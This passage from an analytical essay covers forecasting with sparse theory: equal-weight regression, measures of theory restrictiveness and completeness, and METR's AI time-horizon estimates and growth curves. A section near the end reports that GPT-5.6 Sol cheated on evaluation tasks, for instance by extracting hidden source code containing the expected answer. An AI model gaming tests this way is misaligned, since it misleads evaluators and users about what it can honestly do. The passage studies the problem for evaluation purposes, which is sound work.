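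Dawes put the threshold for using fitted weights at 15 or 20 observations per variable. In *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, Dana and Dawes (2004) recommended fitted weights only for samples with more than 100 observations per variable, or when the errors are extremely small by the standards of social science. They drew samples from large real and synthetic data sets, set the weights using each sample, and scored the predictions on the whole data set.

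That recommendation is too sweeping. The data on 861 psychiatric patients had only 78 observations per variable, yet fitted weights clearly did better. *Simpler Isn't Better*, a partial replication, restricted the simulations to parameter values that are plausible in social science and found that equal weights could perform quite differently. It recommends keeping regression except in the very rare case of strong prior knowledge about how the parameters are related. By the formula above, the threshold depends on how noisy the outcome is and how unequal the true weights are, which may be why the studies disagree.

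Studies disagree about whether correlation between variables favours equal weights or fitted ones. Graefe, Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Do econometric models provide more accurate forecasts when they are more conservative?*, recommend moving the weights towards equality when variables are correlated, because regression then estimates their separate effects poorly. But Ayres (2020), in *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Ordinary Least Squares Versus Equal Weights*, found that fitted weights did relatively better as correlations between the variables rose. A likely reason is that he set each variable's correlation with the outcome separately from the variables' correlations with each other. If two variables have correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 with the outcome and none with each other, their true weights are 0.5 and 0.3. If their correlation with each other is 0.6 instead, the true weights become 0.5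 and 0, which are much further from equal.

Graefe and his co-authors tested their advice on 18 election models from nine countries, which typically had about five elections per variable. Equalising the weights reduced the forecast error by 10%, while shrinking them all towards zero didn't help. An equal-weight index of all the variables used in the different models reduced the error by 26% on average. They have long advocated these methods, so an independent test would be stronger evidence, but the result is what the formula predicts for so few elections.

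Equal weights also leave all the data available for testing. The statistics blog Minimally Sufficient (2018), in *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"*, objects that a model with expert signs and equal weights is built without using the data. But it also proposes that an analyst with very few observations should use all of them to test a model and none to fit one. For example, an analyst with 20 outcomes can score the experts' model on all 20.

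### Rules that ignore most of the information

Some simple rules use even less information. In a study that Dawes describes, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74% of the time on average, but a rule using only the ratio of assets to liabilities was right 80% of the time. Some of the rule's advantage may be luck, since Dawes could have picked any of the five ratios.

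In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate as well as quicker. One rule they study is *take-the-best*, which compares two options on the most reliable clue and moves to the next clue only if the options tie. As with equal weights, the advantage comes from low variance.

The two rules fail in opposite conditions. Suppose three yes-or-no clues have true weights of 4, 2 and 1. An option with only the first clue is better than one with the other two, by 4 to 3, so take-the-best gives the right answer and counting the clues doesn't. If the weights are 3, 2 and 2, the second option is better, and counting is right. A forecaster needs to know whether one clue dominates to choose between the rules. Gigerenzer and Brighton make the same general point that each rule succeeds in some environments and fails in others.

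### How much a theory rules out

Dawes was following up Paul Meehl's comparisons of experts with formulas. Meehl was just as critical of psychologists' theories, most of which predicted only the direction of an effect. Almost everything in psychology is at least slightly related to everything else, so with enough data a worthless theory will get the direction right about half the time. Meehl wanted theorists to make *risky predictions*, which would probably fail if the theory were false. In his example, a theory of climate deserves no credit for predicting rain at some time in April, a little for predicting seven rainy days, and a lot for naming the seven days.

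The economists Drew Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Annie Liang proposed a way to measure something similar, which they call *restrictiveness*. The analyst generates many random data sets, fits the theory to each as closely as possible, and averages the errors. She then divides that average by the average error of a crude baseline. A score of 0 means that the theory can fit anything, and a score of 1 means that it fits the random data no better than the baseline.

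Suppose an exam has easy, medium and hard questions, and the success rates are 20%, 50% and 80% in one of the six possible orders. The baseline predicts 50% for every level, so its squared errors always add up to $30^2 + 0^2 + 30^2 = 1{,}800$.

| Theory | Orders it fits exactly | Average squared error | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any curve through three points | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A straight line, rising or falling | 2 of 6 | 900 | 0.50 |
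| Success never rises with difficulty | 1 of 6 | 1,050 | 0.58 |
| A straight line that never rises | 1 of 6 | 1,350 | 0.75 |

A theory that gives no formula can rule out more than a straight line of unknown direction. Counting parameters would not reveal this. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang found that some economic models with only a few parameters are very flexible. Weak constraints also become a harder test of a theory when they cover many cases. A worthless theory has a one in two chance of ordering two levels of difficulty correctly, but only a one in 40,320 chance of ordering eight.

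The score depends on which data the analyst considers possible. If everyone already agrees that people do worse on harder questions, she should invent only data in which they do. The third theory then has a restrictiveness of 0, because it adds nothing to that assumption.

### How much of the outcome anyone could predict

An analyst can calculate a theory's restrictiveness before any real outcomes arrive, but it doesn't show whether the theory is true. For that she needs data, and she needs to know how much of the outcome is predictable. A dean once dismissed Dawes's admissions formula because its predictions correlated only 0.4 with later faculty ratings, compared with 0.2 for the committee's. "Twice nothing is nothing," he wrote. Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variance is better than explaining 4%, and asked why anyone assumed the other 84% was predictable.

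Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan put a number on this with *completeness*, the share of the predictable variation that a theory captures:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

Each $E$ is an expected error on new data, and $E_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest error any model could achieve with the same variables. If the errors are 100 for the baseline, 70 for the theory and 60 for the best possible model, the theory removes 30% of the baseline's error but is 75% complete.

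Dawes's table gives a rough estimate of how much of the predictable variation equal weights captured. If no model could predict better than the best-fitting weights for each sample, equal weights captured $0.34^2/0.46^2 = 55\%$ of it for the psychiatric patients, 76% for the students' grades and 79% for the faculty ratings. The true limit on prediction may be lower, because the best-fitting weights partly fit noise in the samples, or higher, because a nonlinear model might predict better than any weighted sum.

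Estimating $E_{\text{best}}$ properly takes many outcomes, usually enough to train a flexible algorithm. Completeness is therefore hardest to measure when outcomes are scarce, which is also when forecasters most need theory. Completeness can also mislead on its own, since a curve flexible enough to fit any data will look complete. A good theory scores high on both measures because it rules out most possible results and still fits the observed ones.

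### What to take and what to leave

An analyst can accept some of a thin theory's claims more safely than others. The list runs roughly from safest to least safe.

1. She should take bounds that follow from definitions. A success rate can't be below 0 or above 100%, and no data could show otherwise. Bounds that rest on experience, such as a maximum rate of growth, deserve less trust.
2. She should usually take the variables, because a search through many candidates finds patterns in noise. Armstrong (2011), in *Illusions in Regression Analysis*, describes an exercise with 31 observations and 30 candidate variables, all taken from a book of random numbers. A standard search kept eight variables that appeared to explain 85% of the variance.
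3. She can take signs that experts agree on. Each one halves the range of possible effects, and equal weights need little else.
4. Monotonicity needs more support, because an effect can have the right sign on average and still reverse. A drug may help up to a certain dose and do harm above it.
5. She can take a scale of measurement provisionally. Someone has to decide whether going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task is as big a step as going from 100 hours to 101 or from 100 to 200. Thin theory may favour one answer, but the choice affects every extrapolation, so she should repeat the analysis on another scale.
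6. She shouldn't take an exact curve, because a thin theory permits many and, as in the braking example, the wrong one can fail badly outside the data. During the Second World War, the economist Milton Friedman fitted an equation for how long turbine alloys last under stress and heat. It fitted well and predicted that two new alloys would survive for several hundred hours. In the laboratory, according to Armstrong, one broke after about two hours and the other after about three.
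7. She shouldn't take parameter values unless earlier studies have measured them. Armstrong once wrote down all the coefficients of a demand model before running any regressions, and they forecast fairly well. But economists have measured the effects of price and income on demand many times, so his theory wasn't thin.

### When the sign is wrong

Experts can be wrong about signs too, and a wrong sign does far more damage than wrong weights. In the example with five variables, reversing the sign of the middle one cuts the variance explained from 20% to 7%, whereas leaving that variable out cuts it only to 16%. Including the variable raises the expected correlation only if the forecaster is at least about 74% sure of its sign.

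Experts may not reach that level if they learned the signs from non-experimental data. Armstrong and a colleague compared experimental and non-experimental evidence on 24 causal claims, and the direction of the effect differed between the two in eight. A non-experimental pattern, like the Phillips curve, may still predict similar cases but not the effect of a deliberate change.

A sign that is right for a variable by itself can also be wrong once the model includes other variables. In the example with correlations of 0.5 and 0.3, suppose the two variables correlate at 0.8 with each other. The second variable's true weight is then −0.28, although higher values of it still go with better outcomes. Dawes's method requires each variable's relationship with the outcome to have the same direction whatever the values of the others, so experts should be asked about that direction with the other variables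 held fixed.

The signs of effects are the easiest part of a theory to test. The experts should write them down before the analyst checks them on data the experts haven't seen. If ten signs are independent guesses, there is about a 5% chance that eight or more will be right. A single sign is harder to check. If a variable has a correlation of 0.2 with the outcome, 20 observations will show the right direction about 80% of the time, and it takes about 70 to reach 95%. If the experts' signs are also right 80% of the time and 20 observations point the other way, the two pieces of evidence cancel out. The analyst should then leave the variable out until she has more data or can run an experiment.

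## Measuring what an AI system can do now

METR has to choose a shape for the success curve to turn test results into a time horizon, but there is too little theory to determine which shape is right. METR's staff and several outside analysts have fitted other curves to the same results, and comparing the fits shows how much the time horizon depends on this choice.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

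METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.
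2. The AI system attempts each task several times, usually six to eight. Each attempt either passes or fails.
3. METR fits a logistic success curve to the results.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and does the same for 80%.

The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length $t$ as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

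$$\text{horizon at } p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, $h$ is about 12 hours and $\beta$ is about 0.6. The 80% horizon is therefore $12 \times (1/4)^{1/0.6} \approx 1.2$ hours. The same curve gives Opus 4.6 an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour one.

METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To get a margin of error, METR redraws families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refits the curve each time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours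 or 6.5.

Kwa also warns against treating the 80% horizon as a separate measurement. Two numbers determine the whole curve, so improving on very long tasks can shorten a system's 80% horizon, even if the system does no worse on any task.

### Twelve ways to fit one system

In March 2026 METR compared its usual curve with eleven alternatives, including curves with thicker tails, a curve that never rises above 99.5%, and methods that assume no formula. METR concentrated on Opus 4.6, whose horizon was then the longest and so the closest to the upper end of the task suite, where the data constrain the curve least. Among the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon.

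The usual logistic curve overstates the 50% horizon partly because of failures on very easy tasks. The curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, but AI systems sometimes fail them. On the log score, the penalty for one failure is 6.9 points if the curve predicted a 99.9% chance of success, but only 2.3 points if it predicted 90%. Fitting the curve to reduce these penalties makes it flatter, so it predicts more success on long tasks. When METR changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

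One of the simplest alternatives best predicted held-out task families. It kept the logistic curve but gave every AI system the same slope. For Opus 4.6, it implies a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 36 minutes. METR had tried pulling each system's slope part of the way towards the average, and predictions kept improving the harder it pulled. A shared slope takes this shrinkage to its limit, and it predicted best for the same reason that Dawes's equal weights often do.

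Until 3 March 2026, METR's code contained a penalty that shrank all the slopes towards zero, although there was no good reason to expect slopes near zero. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, so it checked whether the results changed without them. Most systems' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the fall came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.5 had succeeded in no more than half its attempts at each of four of these tasks, whereas Opus 4.6 solved three of the four every time and the other 86% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the system on any of the public tasks. METR thinks Opus 4.6 is simply good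 at this kind of optimisation problem, and that the result shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

Few long tasks are available to constrain the estimate. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five take 16 hours or more.

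The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that about 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Tasks whose times were overestimated are more likely to appear among the longest, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than listed and the longest horizons are probably too high. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the times, measuring how much the horizon rose, and extrapolating back to no noise. This reduced the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks alone. METR places little trust in the exact size of the correction and could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

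Even accurate human times might not reliably measure difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian used their flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty for AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but elsewhere rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their horizon estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's.

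### Theories of the success curve

None of this explains why AI systems succeed less often on longer tasks. An explanation would help, because the 50% horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, is a poor guide to whether anyone can rely on the system. Some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, and evaluators need a theory to extrapolate from the 50% horizon to the task lengths at which it is that reliable.

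The simplest theory comes from Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*. He proposed that a system has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. A long task would then be a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them would fail the whole. A system with an even chance on a 12-hour task has a 25% chance on a 24-hour task, because it has to get through two 12-hour stretches in a row. In general,

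$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

This curve has one parameter where the logistic has two, and Ord thought it fitted METR's early data about as well. It predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, which is fairly close to the prediction.

Hamilton (2026) generalised Ord's curve by letting the failure rate change during a task. He used the Weibull distribution, a standard model of how long machines and patients survive:

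$$p(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

When $\kappa$ is 1, this is Ord's curve. When $\kappa$ is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI system, including values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading systems, and a value of about 0.37 for people.

A third theory, from Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, starts from the idea that longer tasks are more likely to contain an especially hard step. Suppose a task draws $n_T$ random numbers and an AI system draws $n_M$ from the same distribution, and the system succeeds if it has the highest number overall. Each of the $n_M + n_T$ numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success is

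$$\frac{n_M}{n_M+n_T}$$

If $n_T$ is proportional to the task's length, the theory gives exactly METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1. It treats each task as an opponent whose strength grows with its length, and the odds are similar to those between competitors in chess rating systems. Ord replied that comparing the two highest numbers seemed odd, and that requiring the system to pass a series of subtasks of varying difficulty would be more natural.

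The table applies the theories to a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.6, like the one METR fitted to Opus 4.6. The Weibull curve has a $\kappa$ of 0.49, which gives it the same 80% horizon as the logistic curve.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 48-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3 h 52 min | 10 min | 6% |
| Hilton's theory (logistic, slope 1) | 3 h | 7 min | 20% |
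| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 71 min | 20 s | 30% |
| Weibull, $\kappa$ = 0.49 | 71 min | 8 s | 25% |

All four curves agree at 12 hours, but an engineer who needs 99% reliability could hand over ten-minute tasks under one theory and almost nothing under another.

### Which curves the data reject

The data show that a constant failure rate does not describe the curve. Ord gave up the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He noted that the Weibull curve was bound to fit at least as well as his own, since it includes his as a special case, but he was convinced by the fact that $\kappa$ was significantly below 1 for every system. METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 are also evidence against a constant rate, because its 80% horizon is only a tenth of its 50% horizon.

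This doesn't refute the mechanism Ord had in mind. Suppose a system has a constant failure rate within each task, but half the tasks of any given length are easy for it, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. It will complete about 72% of one-hour tasks. If a single failure rate applied to all the tasks, it would complete $0.72^8 = 7\%$ of eight-hour tasks, but it completes 29%, mostly easy ones. Hamilton takes the low values of $\kappa$ as a sign that AI systems get better at a task as they go on, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern without any improvement. METR's data record only whether each attempt passed, which isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations. An evaluator could distinguish them by recording how far into a task each failed attempt went wrong.

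The evidence for Hilton's theory is less decisive. In METR's 2025 data, the slopes of 14 AI systems ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, mostly a little below his prediction of 1. He expected this, because errors in the task lengths flatten the curve. The slope of 0.6 for Opus 4.6 looks too low, but METR's noise correction implies a slope of nearly 0.8. The theory also predicts that different systems have similar slopes on the same tasks, and METR's test on held-out families supports that. Hilton doesn't claim that the theory is complete, since systems can also fail on steps easier than the hardest one.

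The data don't show whether a logistic or a Weibull curve fits better when the slopes are fitted freely. Hamilton compared the two on 14 AI systems using BIC, and each curve scored better on seven. His combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic, but the curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success, where most of the information is, and separate at the ends. The 99% horizons in the table differ by a factor of 2.6 because the curves there share an 80% horizon. When each curve is fitted freely, Ord says, the Weibull's 99% horizon is about a twentieth of the logistic's. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds its mechanism more plausible, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

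More data could settle the matter in principle, but METR is right not to publish a 99% horizon with the tasks it has. Kwa estimates in METR's note that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than METR has in total. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible because of scoring mistakes, a perfect system would score 98% at every task length, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

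### Tasks of average difficulty and the average task

Two tasks that take people an hour may differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a system has an even chance on each task of that length, and a user who reruns a failed task may see it fail again.

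Item response theory can take this variation into account. Psychologists developed it for exams, where a student's raw score depends on which questions she happened to get. The model jointly estimates an ability for each student and a difficulty for each question. In its usual form, each question also has a *discrimination*, which measures how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. METR's curve is similar, but it uses the time a task takes humans in place of difficulty, and it gives a slope to each AI system instead of each task.

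In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted an item response model in which a task's difficulty depends partly on its length and partly on a random term specific to that task. He pointed out that an 80% horizon can mean two things. The *typical* horizon is the length at which the system has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for that length. The *marginal* horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of all tasks of that length.

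Suppose that a system has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task of average difficulty. Suppose also that a third of one-hour tasks are of average difficulty, a third are easier, and a third are harder by the same amount on the statistical model's scale. If the system's chance is 99% on the easier tasks and 17% on the harder ones, its average success rate is only 65%. The harder tasks lower the average much more than the easier ones raise it, because success was already likely. If the chance on a task of average difficulty were 50% instead, the three chances would be 95%, 50% and 5%, and the average would also be 50%.

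Moss argued that METR's method gives roughly the typical horizon, and that its 80% horizons were therefore about ten times too long for practical purposes. METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Moss's model gave a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of less than a minute.

METR staff replied that their curve is closer to the marginal version. They fit it to every attempt on every task, including the unusually hard ones, and never calculate an average difficulty for each task length. Moss accepted that he had described METR's method wrongly, but still doubted that it measures the marginal horizon exactly, since METR doesn't explicitly average over the range of difficulties.

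METR has the stronger argument about what its curve represents, but estimates of the horizon's length still differ widely. For what seems to have been Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, and Moss's marginal horizon was about 5 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had also built an item response model and calculated marginal horizons, which were about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. He suspected that his results differed from Moss's because of tasks whose lengths researchers had estimated. Moss treated all the scatter around the trend as real variation in difficulty, including scatter caused by errors in those estimates, whereas the statistician handled these tasks separately.

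If that explanation is right, Moss's marginal horizons are too short, because errors in the human times make tasks of equal length look more varied than they are. But the statistician's model has a similar weakness, since he says only about five of the 30 longest tasks had human times. Both analysts used a more sophisticated model than METR's, but one cut the estimate about eightfold and the other doubled it. Better human times would do more to settle the question than another model.

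### One ability or several?

Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index both represent an AI system's capability as a single quantity, which places all systems on one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI produces the index by combining scores from many benchmarks.

METR's own results show the limits of its time-horizon method. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks in 2025. The best systems had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in mathematics, science questions and programming, but their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where they had to operate a computer through its screen or web pages. The size of the gap is uncertain, because METR had only overall scores for some benchmarks and had to use a slope from its own task suite. But in one of the computer-use benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks, which better reasoning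 would not have fixed, were involved in 75% of the failures its developers examined.

A ranking based on a single number can also change with the mix of tasks, even when the systems stay the same. Suppose system A completes 80% of coding tasks and 20% of screen tasks, while system B completes half of each. They tie at 50% on a test with equal numbers of both, but A leads 65% to 50% on a test with three coding tasks for every screen task.

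Analysts often use *factor analysis* to find out how many abilities lie behind a set of scores. The method looks for a small number of hidden quantities that would account for the correlations between tests. But AI systems improve at many things at once. If each new system gained 10 points in coding and 5 in screen tasks, the two scores would be perfectly correlated and one factor would explain all the variation, even if the skills were entirely separate. A developer that trained its next system only on code would break the pattern, much as a new policy broke the Phillips curve. One factor may therefore summarize past systems well without being an autonomous relation in Haavelmo's sense.

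Evaluators can instead describe each task by what it demands. Experts rate how much reasoning, background knowledge or visual perception the task requires, and the evaluator estimates the level each system can handle on each scale. If a system can handle hard reasoning but only simple perception, the evaluator can predict that it will fail a short on-screen task that a time horizon would suggest is easy. Human time measures tasks on only one scale. Rating several demands makes good use of limited theory, but it requires many more ratings, and the experts may leave out a demand that matters.

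### Whether the test measures the right thing

*Construct validity* is how well a test measures the quality it is said to measure. A success curve can fit perfectly and predict held-out tasks well but still be a poor measure of the ability people want to know about.

Evaluators can check one part of validity from test results. If human time stands for difficulty, systems should do worse on tasks that take people longer. METR found this pattern on its own suite and on a programming benchmark, but related measures of size often failed to track difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, its 50% horizon would exceed 1,000 minutes of video, but that figure is a poor guide to how it would handle any demanding task. METR suspects that a question about a long video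 takes no more steps than a question about a short one. On a set of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with pay, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer.

METR therefore excluded a benchmark when, for most systems, doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than about 28%. Nguyen and Fithian's diagnostic plots are a more informative check. They recommend publishing the plots alongside the horizons, especially as developers of new benchmarks adopt the same measure.

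Test results can't show whether the tasks resemble real work. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge of earlier decisions. Its two-hour tasks are closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than to what an experienced one could. METR later found that AI systems did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* adds that a horizon depends on whose completion times it is based on and which family of tasks the test uses. Two 12-hour horizons measured on different suites are therefore not the same achievement.

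METR has begun to address some of these gaps. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. When AI systems designed new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks need judgement, and developers can't easily train systems on them because no program can check the answer.

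Naam makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He says that internal data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap between real performance and some well-known forecasts is growing. Data from actual use are the right kind of evidence for this question, and curve fitting can't replace them. But people choose which work to give an AI system and may give better systems harder work, so a flat success rate in use could hide an improvement. An evaluator could avoid this by giving old and new systems the same random sample of real tasks.

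### When the system cheats

Even with the tasks and the curve fixed, an evaluator has to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The system cheated more often than any public system METR had tested with the same standard software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

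METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas all the reasonable curves for Opus 4.6 agreed to within a factor of about 1.5.

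Manski's treatment of missing data helps interpret the three values. The attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated are missing data on what it could do honestly. Counting them all as failures assumes that it would never have solved those tasks honestly, and counting them all as successes assumes that it always would have. Honest attempts would probably have produced a figure in between. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the system cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve. If it cheated mainly when it was stuck, the 71 hours is too high. Dropping the attempts also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong system, which is why the interval is so wide.

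METR's standard rule counts it as a failure when an AI system passes a test by finding a hidden answer or a flaw in the test environment. This rule is the right one for someone who wants to delegate work, because a program that only appears to pass its tests is useless to her. It is less suitable for someone worried about dangerous capabilities, because finding such answers and flaws takes skill.

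METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading systems. In effect, it gave a prior based on earlier systems more weight than its own test. That was reasonable because the test could establish so little, but the same reasoning would make a real jump in ability harder to notice. METR also thinks that prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often systems cheat. Closing the loopholes, stating the rules more clearly and rerunning the same tasks would therefore narrow the range much more than improving the success curve would.

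## Extending the trend in AI capabilities

Forecasting what AI systems will do in 2030 requires METR's success curve and a second curve for how the time horizon grows from one system to the next. Several analysts have fitted such growth curves to largely the same METR results. Their forecast dates differ by years, and one group thinks growth may soon level off.

### Four curves and their dates

In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted a straight line to the horizon on a scale where a straight line means exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. This gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. He also fitted a quadratic and a power law, which both let growth speed up, and a curve that levels off. The table gives his forecasts for the 50% horizon.

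| Growth curve | One month | 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential) | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never | – |

The 125-year figure comes from Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He estimates that a system needs a horizon of about that length to replace all the programmers at an AI company. The choice of threshold matters about as much as the choice of curve. Going from a one-month horizon to 125 years, or 1,500 months, takes 10.6 doublings, which is nearly four years at 4.3 months per doubling.

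Each interval in the table is calculated as if its curve were right. The straight line's interval covers 28 months, but the intervals of the three rising curves together cover 63, and under the fourth curve the date may never come. Moss warns that even these intervals are too narrow, because he treated the human completion times as exact.

He also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, a "singularity". The data hardly moved the estimated date from his prior, so an analyst who started out expecting 2030 or 2040 would still expect roughly the same date after seeing the data.

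Within the power-law family, growth slower than exponential fits the data badly. But the curve that levels off belongs to another family and fits about as well as the rest, so this result depends on which curves the analyst allows. At the suggestion of METR's staff, Moss added the older systems, back to GPT-2 in 2019. The scores of the four curves then differed by at most about 3 points, and all four fit poorly around a visible kink in 2024, when growth sped up.

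Moss in effect takes the fourth position, since he publishes the dates from every curve and lets readers apply their own priors. Stacking the curves would not help much, because their scores are too close to give much basis for weighting them.

### A theory of two technologies

Ge and colleagues offer a reason to prefer a particular shape. They divide AI capability into two technologies. *Base* capability comes from bigger models and more data. *Reasoning* comes from training a system to work through a problem in steps before it answers, which became common after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. The horizon at time $t$ is

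$$h(t) = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\bigr)$$

where $b$ and $r$ are both S-curves, and $r$ counts only for systems trained to reason. The two multiply because reasoning is of little use without a good base model.

Suppose the first technology raises the horizon tenfold and levels off just as the second starts to raise it another tenfold. The record will look like one steady exponential with a hundredfold gain, although neither technology can keep raising the horizon. On this theory, exponential progress lasts as long as new technologies keep arriving, and a curve fitted to past data can't show whether another one is coming. Ge and colleagues say that only domain knowledge can show that.

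Their fit puts the turning point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, in November 2024 for base capability and June 2026 for reasoning. They also fitted a single S-curve to the horizons without dividing them into two technologies, and its turning point is 6 June 2025.

This is the first position, because a theory of the process fixes the form of the two-part model. But the theory is thin. It correctly identifies a variable that matters, whether a system has reasoning training, and then adds that each technology follows an S-curve and that the two multiply. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the multiplication still needs testing. They also prove a theorem about the shape of the curve, but for a simpler model in which plain S-curves multiply. The logarithm of a plain S-curve only bends downwards, so each doubling takes at least as long as the one before. The simpler model therefore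 can't produce the kink of 2024, whereas the fitted model can because its reasoning factor starts near one and then rises sharply.

### Minutes or doublings

The strongest-looking evidence for an S-curve compares how closely five curves fit METR's time horizons. The squared errors come from Ge and colleagues, and the typical error is the square root of each.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss, in minutes | What the fitting procedure optimised |
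|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 | Squared error in minutes |
| Two technologies, S-curves | 204 | 14 | Probability of the task results |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 | Squared error in logarithms |
| Two technologies, flexible curves | 512 | 23 | Probability of the task results |
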